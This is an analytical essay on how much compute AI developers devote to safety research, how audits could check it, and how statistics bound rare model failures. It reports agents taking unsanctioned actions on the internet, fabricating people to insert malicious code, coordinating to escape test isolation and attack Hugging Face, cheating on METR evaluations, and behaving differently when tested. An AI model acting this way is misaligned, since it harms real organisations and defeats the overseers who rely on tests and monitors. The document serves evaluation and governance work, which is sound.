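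A developer can also keep capability research out of the total. AI Futures Project describes a developer that pays an outside firm to generate training data and send it back, so that the compute appears in the outside firm's accounts. A developer could also train new models on its conversations with customers, so that some of the compute it reports as customer service helps improve capabilities. The group proposes that developers agree to do neither.

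### Logging and auditing compute

Dean and Larsen propose a system for catching this. They designed it to check whether companies have slowed capability research, but it would also produce the figures for a safety share.

Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses. For every job, it would record the type of chip, the hours, who started the job, and the kind of work. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the data, and any AI agent that launched the job. Recording the agent will matter more as agents start a growing share of experiments. The database would include customers' conversations unless the customer had an agreement that the company keeps no data, in which case an auditor couldn't go back and read what the account was doing.

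The company would next convert all its chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, so that it couldn't inflate safety's share by giving safety teams older chips. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs, counting any work that improves capabilities as capability research even if it also helps safety. In the example with 12 units of mixed work, the company would have to report a safety share of 4%. This rule makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety work. But a promising safety method that also improves the model would add nothing to the reported share, so a manager trying to meet a minimum might turn the project down.

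The company would then publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of its error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects that it claims don't advance capabilities. It would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

Thirty projects are enough to find large-scale relabelling but not small amounts of it. If a fraction *f* of the compute behind these projects has the wrong label, and a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, then:

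chance that the sample contains at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

| Mislabelled fraction | Chance that one report reveals it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |

After six reports with fresh samples, the chance of detecting even the 2% case rises to 97%, or somewhat less if the same long projects keep appearing. Recognizing mislabelled projects is the harder problem. If a reader can identify only one in five because the company has written plausible descriptions, relabelling a tenth of the compute is as hard to detect in a single report as relabelling 2% would be if the reader recognized every mislabelled project.

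Dean and Larsen admit that this basic version isn't strong enough when companies have a lot to gain by cheating, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it is accurate enough for their purpose. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts capability work from 66% of its compute (including customer use that feeds into training) to 20%, which an auditor could hardly miss. But with that margin of error, a reported safety share of 5% could mean a true share anywhere from zero to 11%. An audit could confirm a move from 5% to 25%, but not one from 5% to 8%.

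They also want the disclosures to have legal weight. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. A chief executive who has to sign the figures would have a reason to check them. Penalties won't stop every error, because staff may gradually come to choose convenient labels without intending to deceive anyone.

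### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

AI Futures Project would avoid most of the need to classify research as safety or capability work by making companies publish the results of the research they do with their safety compute and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it, and its competitors would get the benefits. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding what the work was for. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety groups.

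Publishing safety work would make some of it less relevant. A developer won't want to run published experiments on its best model if they would reveal how the model works, so researchers may end up studying an older or simpler one. The group would allow companies to withhold details such as a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. But each exception would again require some of the judgement that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

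The group therefore suggests starting at about 5%, an amount small enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. The minimum would rise towards 25% once the system seemed to be producing little besides safety research. In its modelling, the group assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly, so a fifth of the safety compute is in effect capability research.

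### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Where the extra compute for safety comes from is easy to overlook in a slogan like "25% for safety", but it determines who bears the burden and how much development slows down.

Gan models a period of rapid progress, from the point where AI can fully automate coding to the point where it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, with the 50/5/45 split, the period lasts 18 months. Installed compute doubles every six months. The modeled risk, a permanent loss of human control, has two parts. One accumulates with each month a capable model is in use, and the other comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both.

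The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it gets:

speed = (productivity of the current model) × √(compute for capability research)

Halving the research share therefore cuts the speed to 71% of what it was. The delay is modest because compute also keeps growing. By the formula, moving 5 points of compute from capability research to safety, which doubles the safety share, would lengthen the 18 months by about 0.6 months. Halving the research share would add about four months. If the AI Futures Project's minimums left capability research with an effective 10% of compute, including the indirect help from safety research, they would add about ten months.

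If the same 5 percentage points come instead from the 45% of compute that serves customers, new models arrive on time but customers lose a ninth of their compute. Gan also assumes that the value of services grows with the square root of compute, so customers lose about 6% of the value.

Taking compute from capability research supports the same amount of safety research as taking it from customers, so Gan compares the side effects. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives. It also means more months with dangerous models in use, and it delays the benefits customers would get from the finished models. How much that delay matters depends on what happens to the research chips when the rapid period ends. If the company can use them all to serve customers, finishing a month earlier is very valuable, and it is better to take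 the safety compute from customers during the rapid period. If the chips are no good for serving customers, delay matters much less, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research too.

In the baseline, a company should take the safety compute from customers if customers would have at least 63.5% of the compute after the finish. Customers start with 45%, so they would reach that share if the company could turn over at least 37% of its freed research chips to them.

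This result depends on the 50/5/45 split, and some real companies may divide their compute quite differently. Gan notes that one frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. Customers who have only 27% would lose nearly 10% of the value of their services if 5 points were taken from them, while the company would hardly notice losing 5 points from such a large research share. On those figures, companies that want to raise the safety share should start with capability research.

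### Early and late safety work

Gan finds that customer-funded safety research should be largest, relative to customers' own compute, at the start of the rapid period. Research finished earlier reduces risk in more of the later stages. If the period has three stages with 10 points of risk each, and a project cuts the risk in every later stage by a fifth, finishing it in the first stage removes 4 points, finishing it in the second removes 2, and finishing it in the third removes none. Customers' compute also becomes more valuable as models improve, so customers lose less if it is taken at the start.

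In 2023, OpenAI pledged an amount of compute to safety "over the next four years", so it could have used all of it in the last year and still kept the pledge. A requirement meant to produce early work has to include dates.

The case for early work depends on Gan's assumption that safety knowledge grows with the share of compute that safety receives, not with the amount. Since compute doubles every six months, a 5% share is eight times as much compute at the end of the 18 months as at the start, but in the model researchers learn no more from it. If more compute does mean more learning, waiting looks better. AI Futures Project also thinks that extra time is most valuable late in the process, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Gan accepts that the result could fail if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough.

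Nobody has measured how quickly it does. A developer could sensibly start early on work that takes a long time or doesn't need the newest models, such as building secure computing clusters and training researchers, and keep some compute for problems that appear only in later models.

### What the fall from 75% to 51% means

The 11.5% of services that customers give up in Gan's main scenario is equal to about two months' worth. Under the square-root rule, that means giving up about 22% of their compute, because 0.885² is about 0.78. If the division stayed constant, the customer share would fall from 45% to about 35%, and the safety share would rise from 5% to about 15%.

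Gan's two falls in the probability of catastrophe, from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14%, look different but contain the same assumption about how well safety research works. In models like this, the probability comes from the hazard added up over the whole period, H:

probability = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.39, and 51% to 0.71. For 25% and 14%, H is 0.29 and 0.15. In both cases, the extra safety compute cuts the accumulated hazard by almost half. If the same held at lower levels, a 10% risk would fall to about 5%, and a 1% risk to about 0.5%.

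The starting probabilities are assumptions. The AI Futures Project gives the 75% in its proposal "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to control. The near-halving also depends on Gan's assumption about how safety research works, and nobody has observed a developer triple its safety compute and halve its risk. If tripling safety compute removed only 5% of the hazard, a 75% risk would fall to about 73%.

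Gan's model comes from a single-author working paper. Gan used Anthropic's AI model Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and checked the output. The model's comparison of funding sources is more useful than its probabilities. The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research stays the same whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on where the compute should come from. The choice also has little effect on the risk at the baseline budget, where the best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point more than taking compute only from customers.

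### Committing before anyone knows how safety research works

A regulator would have to set the shares before learning whether safety progress comes mainly from compute or from time. Gan tests this choice with minimax regret. The table below uses an invented example to show the percentage probability of catastrophe under three rules that cost customers the same amount. Regret, the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, is in brackets.

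| Who gives up compute | Progress comes mainly from compute | Progress comes mainly from time |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 (0) | 54 (3) |
| Capability research | 55 (5) | 51 (0) |
| Both | 52 (2) | 52 (1) |

Taking compute from both has the smallest maximum regret, 2 points. A regulator who picked it would never have the best rule, but would always be within 2 points of it. Gan compares constant shares similarly, across several assumptions about how safety research works, and finds that committing early usually does little harm. The test can't show the regret if safety research works in a way that Gan didn't include.

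The result also weakens if safety research improves capabilities. Every increase in the safety share then speeds up development of the models that the safety work is meant to control, which changes the downsides of each rule and which rules the regulator can accept. Research that serves both purposes also makes audits difficult. Measuring how much a company's safety projects improve its models would make the reported share more accurate and show whether a fixed share is a safe commitment.

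### Starting low or starting early

The auditing problem and the timing problem justify different schedules. A regulator worried about relabelling would start the minimum at 5% and raise it slowly, as the AI Futures Project suggests. If early knowledge protects against everything that follows, the regulator should start with a high minimum.

A developer can avoid some of this conflict by raising the share itself before any law requires it, since it knows better than an auditor what its researchers are doing. By Gan's formula, doubling a 5% share by taking compute from capability research would delay an 18-month programme by about 18 days. A developer that takes the danger seriously should readily accept that delay, provided it has enough safety researchers to use the chips. Raising the share to 25% is a much bigger decision and needs better evidence that the extra research works.

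Even a well-audited share measures only how much compute goes to safety research. A developer could devote a quarter of its compute to excellent research and ignore the results. AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself instead of to people. More safety compute might help, but the company first needs to take the model out of use, and a minimum share doesn't require that. The group would prefer to limit the risk each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors, but admits that such estimates are subjective and that companies would press the assessors to lower them. Compute is easier to count, so a company could still report the percentage, along with the decisions that its safety research changed, such as a release it delayed or a monitor it rebuilt.

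## How many tests are enough for a failure that can be named

A developer uses some of its safety compute to test its models. If it is looking for a named failure, meaning one described precisely enough that a test can show whether it occurred, it can use statistics to decide when to stop testing. For example, "the agent contacts a computer outside its assigned network" is precise enough because someone can check the network records after each run, whereas "the agent behaves badly" is too vague. Failures that nobody described in advance require other methods.

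### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the runs are independent, so one result doesn't affect another. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, the developer can ask how high *p* would have to be for such a good record to be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

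Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. After *n* runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

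| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 |

A developer that completes 30,000 clean runs has done a lot of testing, but its model could still fail 1,000 times a day. That may be acceptable if the failure is a rude reply. It is not if the failure is a working recipe for nerve gas. The planner should therefore start from the number of failures that would be tolerable and work backwards:

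clean runs needed = 3 × number of uses / tolerable number of failures

If even one failure across all the model's future uses would be too many, the developer needs at least three times as many test runs as there will be uses. A large company could afford to run millions of short conversations, but not millions of long tasks by AI agents. If each task costs $50 in computing power, 30,000 runs cost $1.5 million and 30 million cost $1.5 billion.

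A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is ten times better than the 1 in 10,000 standard, but it has only a 74% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. The developer could instead allow one failure in about 47,000 runs, which supports the same claim. This requires 58% more testing but raises the good model's chance of passing to 92%.

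Developers can also pass by trying repeatedly. Suppose a company tests 20 slightly different versions of a model, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and releases the first to complete 30,000 clean runs. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A requirement should make the developer report every attempt, including abandoned ones.

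### The limits of testing very reliable software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to fly airliners. The usual standard for a failure that would destroy the aircraft was less than one per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that nobody could test a program for long enough to demonstrate that it met this standard. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the time to 34 years.

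They also examined a popular way around the problem, in which several teams write the program separately and the aircraft follows the majority output. The combined system could be extremely reliable if the programs failed independently, but showing that they do would take as much testing as before.

The same problem affects AI developers that rely on layers of monitoring. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 escape attempt in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same attempt only once in a million. But if they share a blind spot, and the second misses a fifth of whatever gets past the first, both will miss 1 attempt in 5,000, which is 200 times as many. Testing each monitor separately can't reveal this, and demonstrating the one-in-a-million figure directly would take about 3 million staged escape attempts.

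Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If engineers begin with no idea how reliable a program is, a long period without failure gives them only about even odds of another period of the same length. For separate runs, and treating every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the formula is:

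chance that the next *m* runs are clean = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 30,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean is about 50%. At ten million uses a day, 30,000 runs take just over four minutes. Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence, such as a careful development process, could make up the difference between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability the aircraft needs. They thought it could help a little, but not by several factors of ten.

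Most AI failures would do less harm than the loss of an airliner, so developers can often accept failure rates that testing can demonstrate. They can also extend the test to real customers. In this example, a release to 1% of users would produce 100,000 uses a day, and 30,000 in about seven hours. Such a release is reasonable only if the company would notice a failure and could undo the harm.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

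AISI's *Incident Report* covers a computer-security challenge that AISI ran 122 times between July 25 and 28, 2026, with agents from seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst run, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

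The failure rate was 10 out of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The breakdown by model is more useful. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), nine of the ten failures came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% range |
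|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to 7% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall 8% isn't a good estimate for any of the models, and it would have been higher if AISI had given more of the runs to Mythos 5. The five models with clean records averaged only about nine runs each. Nine clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 28%, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.

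If all 122 runs had been clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 3/122, or about 2.5%, so AISI still couldn't have ruled out one unsanctioned action in every 40 runs. A smaller test could have missed the problem, since a model that fails 21% of the time has about a 31% chance of getting through five runs without a failure.

Small samples are common in tests of what models can do. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, solved one of AISI's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. The 95% intervals for these success rates are roughly 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%. Such wide intervals matter less when the question is whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, because one success shows that it does. It is much harder to show that a model lacks the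 ability, since ten failed attempts leave open a success rate of up to 26%.

### Runs that are not independent

The calculations for AISI's runs assume that the runs were independent, but some agents influenced later ones. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent had deliberately published its login details for this purpose. One agent's misconduct could therefore make the next agent's more likely, so the ten runs amount to fewer than ten independent observations and the true interval is wider.

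Repeating a task can also make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a developer runs each of 300 tasks 100 times and gets 30,000 clean results. If failure depends only on chance within each run, the bound is 1 in 10,000. If it depends entirely on the task, because some tasks always trigger it and others never do, the developer has tested only 300 cases and the bound is 1 in 100. AISI's 122 runs all came from one challenge on two simulated networks. From them we can estimate fairly well how often these agents misbehave in that setting, but we can learn almost nothing about how the rate varies between tasks.

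Anthropic's search of its own records shows how a shared cause can distort a rate. After learning that its models had reached the open internet during security tests, the company scanned a large set of transcripts and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Anthropic reports that this review found the four incidents already known and no others as serious. Four in 9.2 million is about 1 in 2.3 million. But all four happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. This average rate is far too low for tests with that fault and may be too high for the other transcripts.

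The search could also have missed some incidents. If a reviewer catches only a fraction *d* of failures, the rule of three becomes:

*p* ≈ 3 / (*d* × *n*)

Anthropic's one check on *d* is that the review found all four incidents the company already knew about. But a reviewer that catches only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. A better check would be to plant a few hundred realistic failures among the transcripts and count how many the reviewer finds.

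### Test conditions unlike real use

AISI ran its agents with open internet access and without the developers' misuse filters, to see the most the models could do. Customers normally get models with those filters on, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. These runs should still count, because customers write faulty instructions too. Some agents also went beyond their permitted targets when their instructions were correct. The best course is to report separate rates for faulty and correct instructions and let readers decide which is closer to their own case.

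A test can leave out the situations in which a failure would be worthwhile for the model. In separate tests, AISI found no case of three Anthropic models sabotaging research, but warned that a sophisticated model might do so only when confident of success. If the tests never included a situation where the model was confident of success, running them more often wouldn't lower the bound on how often it would sabotage research in one. Clean runs are also weaker evidence if a model behaves better whenever it detects a test. Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

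AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its past evaluations by the time iTnews reported on the incident. Even if every transcript were clean, the resulting upper bound on the failure rate, 1 in 13,000, would apply to the mix of tasks and models in those transcripts, and many of those models are older and less capable. A developer can't apply a clean record to a new model without showing that it behaves like the models already tested.

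### Effort per attempt

A model may fail to do something dangerous because the testers gave it too little to work with. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the other software around it. Its abilities also depend on how much computing power each attempt may use, which developers often measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

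In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI tested how the token limit affects the performance of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59% without improving the model or the instructions, and performance was still rising at the highest limit.

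The token limit also affects how much misconduct a test reveals. The Mythos 5 agent that attacked the open-source project kept trying until it ran out of tokens, according to XenoSpectrum. If it had been given half as many, AISI would have seen less of its misconduct and might have judged it less persistent.

A persistent user can also ask the same question many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

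| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of these models would have scored nearly the same on an ordinary test. With more attempts, the least safe of the four gave a harmful answer to about four times as many requests as the safest.

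The automated judge could have caused some of this increase. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag about 63% of requests after 10,000 answers to each, even for a perfect model. But it flagged only 18% of requests for Olmo, so its error rate on that model's answers can't be much above 1 in 50,000. If it is about as accurate on the other models, most of the 74% flagged for Llama-3.1-8B are real failures. Anyone setting a test of this size should have people check a sample of the flagged answers.

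With a fixed budget, more effort per attempt means fewer attempts. A billion tokens allows 100 attempts at 10 million tokens each, or 10 attempts at 100 million. If no attempt produces the failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% for the weaker attempts and 26% for the stronger ones. For a dangerous ability, the stronger attempts are usually more useful, because an attacker who can afford 100 million tokens won't stop at 10 million. The requirement should state the effort per attempt as well as the number of attempts, and could base that effort on the most that a chosen class of attacker can spend.

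### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes more runs won't help because the problem is how to score them. In June, the research group METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not measure how long the model itself keeps working.

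GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested using the same software.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
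| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task. It succeeds honestly in 30, cheats in 40 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers leave those attempts out. With 10,000 attempts, they could estimate each rate more precisely, but the gap between the rates would be just as large.

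METR also had too few long tasks. After it excluded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative tasks, which is why the interval for 71 hours is so wide. More runs of its shorter tasks could show that the model reliably finishes a day's work, but not whether it can finish a month's. More runs of the same long tasks might only produce more cheating. METR needs new long tasks without the loopholes, and these take people time to write and check.

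METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion may well be right, but it rested on evidence from outside the test. Requiring a certain number of runs to measure the time horizon would not have prevented this. A planner would do better to require a stated number of usable long tasks and a rule for scoring cheating that the testers set before they see the results.

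### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Suppose one prompt in a hundred million gets a model to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably miss it, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred such prompts. Several groups have tried to estimate rates this low from smaller samples.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure how likely each test prompt is to cause the failure. A prompt that gets a refusal every time testers try it may still have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. For some kinds of failure, they can calculate this chance directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. They then extrapolate from the ten most dangerous prompts to larger numbers of prompts.

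The pattern is a power law, and an example shows how it works. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. The method assumes it will shrink by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in prompts:

| Number of prompts | Chance of harm from the most dangerous prompt |
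|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 1 in 32,000 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴, or about 1 in 2,400 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts for the most dangerous prompt came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler alternative.

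Forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were off by about fiftyfold on average, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Some of those errors may not matter, since one-in-a-trillion and one-in-a-quadrillion chances are both negligible for most purposes. But the researchers also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had measured, and they drew both sets from the same source, whereas real users change their prompts, especially after they find something that works.

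A later test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, was much less encouraging. They took real user prompts labeled as toxic and forecast how likely a model would be to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the most dangerous prompts was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was more than 60 times too low, although they were forecasting for only about eight times as many prompts as they had measured.

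They identify two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the pattern continues in a straight line on the method's scale. The second is that the test prompts include the kinds that will cause the worst failures in use. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the sample, the forecast can't account for its effects. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest training models so that their failures follow a more predictable pattern. On the toxic prompts, this typically cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about three. A regulator could allow for the first kind of error by requiring a forecast 100 times lower than the rate it can accept, but no fixed margin covers kinds of prompt missing from the sample.

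Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter a model's internal workings to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. Suppose 200 of its 500 answers are harmful, and each of those is 4,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the real model. The estimated rate for the real model is:

(200 / 500) × (1 / 4,000) = 1 in 10,000

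The rule of three would require 30,000 clean runs to show that a failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. In tests, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The tests could compare it only with runs of 10,000 answers, though, so its accuracy for much rarer failures is unknown. Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording, and harmless changes in wording sometimes shifted the probability by several factors of ten. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures may itself be dangerous.

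For agents, testers can restart a run from the moment just before something went wrong. Anthropic did this with the July attack on the open-source project. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports. To get an overall rate, the tester has to multiply by the chance of reaching that point:

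overall rate = chance of reaching the point × chance of attacking from there

If an agent reaches such a point once in 1,000 runs, an attack rate of 83% from there works out to about 1 attack in 1,200 runs. A hundred replays would measure the 83% fairly well, while ordinary testing would need about 100,000 runs to reach that point as often. But the tester still has to estimate how often agents get there, and another model may reach an equally dangerous point by a different route that the replays don't cover.

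## Testing for failures that nobody has listed

An unlisted failure is a type of failure that the test plan did not describe in advance. Until somebody describes it, testers cannot replay it, count it or set a pass mark for it. One of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 began with an unlisted failure during a test of something else.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most the models could do.

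Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own technical report shows how many of its precautions depended on assumptions that turned out to be false:

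| Precaution | Assumption behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A separate environment for each agent | Agents could not influence one another | They left messages in a shared service that supplied them with software |
| No direct internet access | The shared service offered no way out | Agents found an unknown flaw in it and got online |
| Hacking filters switched off | Isolation would contain anything the models tried | Once isolation failed, no filter blocked the attack |
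| Tasks with a correct answer | Agents would look for that answer | No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among them |
| Alerts to staff on call | Staff would stop a dangerous run | They investigated an alert on June 27 and let the run continue |

The two reports differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents attacked a real company to get around an obstacle that did not exist. A test plan would have been very unlikely to include this scenario.

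The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes anything else it removed that was important to their conclusions. One of them, a specialist in this kind of danger, had not expected the attack and later published a personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

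But much of it was not new to OpenAI by July. In May, agents had already left one another notes and reached the internet through the same service, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of the service. The staff rebuilt it and resumed the cyber tests on July 7, and agents were online again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

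Once an agent had been seen sending a message to another agent without permission, this was a known failure, and OpenAI could have tested for it in June. A budget for finding unexpected failures therefore has to include people who write a test for each one and have the authority to stop a run in the meantime.

### Three organisations and a false assumption

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Four of the runs affected the same organisation, and the models reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

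These models could reach real systems without breaking out of anything, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had left the machines online. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference, because the three models faced different situations.

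Both incidents came from faults in the test environment, which nobody was testing, so adding more hacking tasks to the test would not have prevented them. Anthropic thinks that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Checking the routes is cheap and doesn't require a theory of what a model might do once it is online.

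### Experts without a checklist

Expert probing means giving skilled people time with a model and asking them to find whatever is wrong with it. Guidance for developers has recommended this for some time. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to do extensive adversarial testing to find dangerous abilities and unexpected properties, and to track important risks that nobody can measure yet.

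It is hard to judge how well probing works, because nobody knows what the experts missed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a fault. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores answers during training. If that system wrongly favoured recipes containing chocolate, for example, the model would add chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim or how the researchers had trained it.

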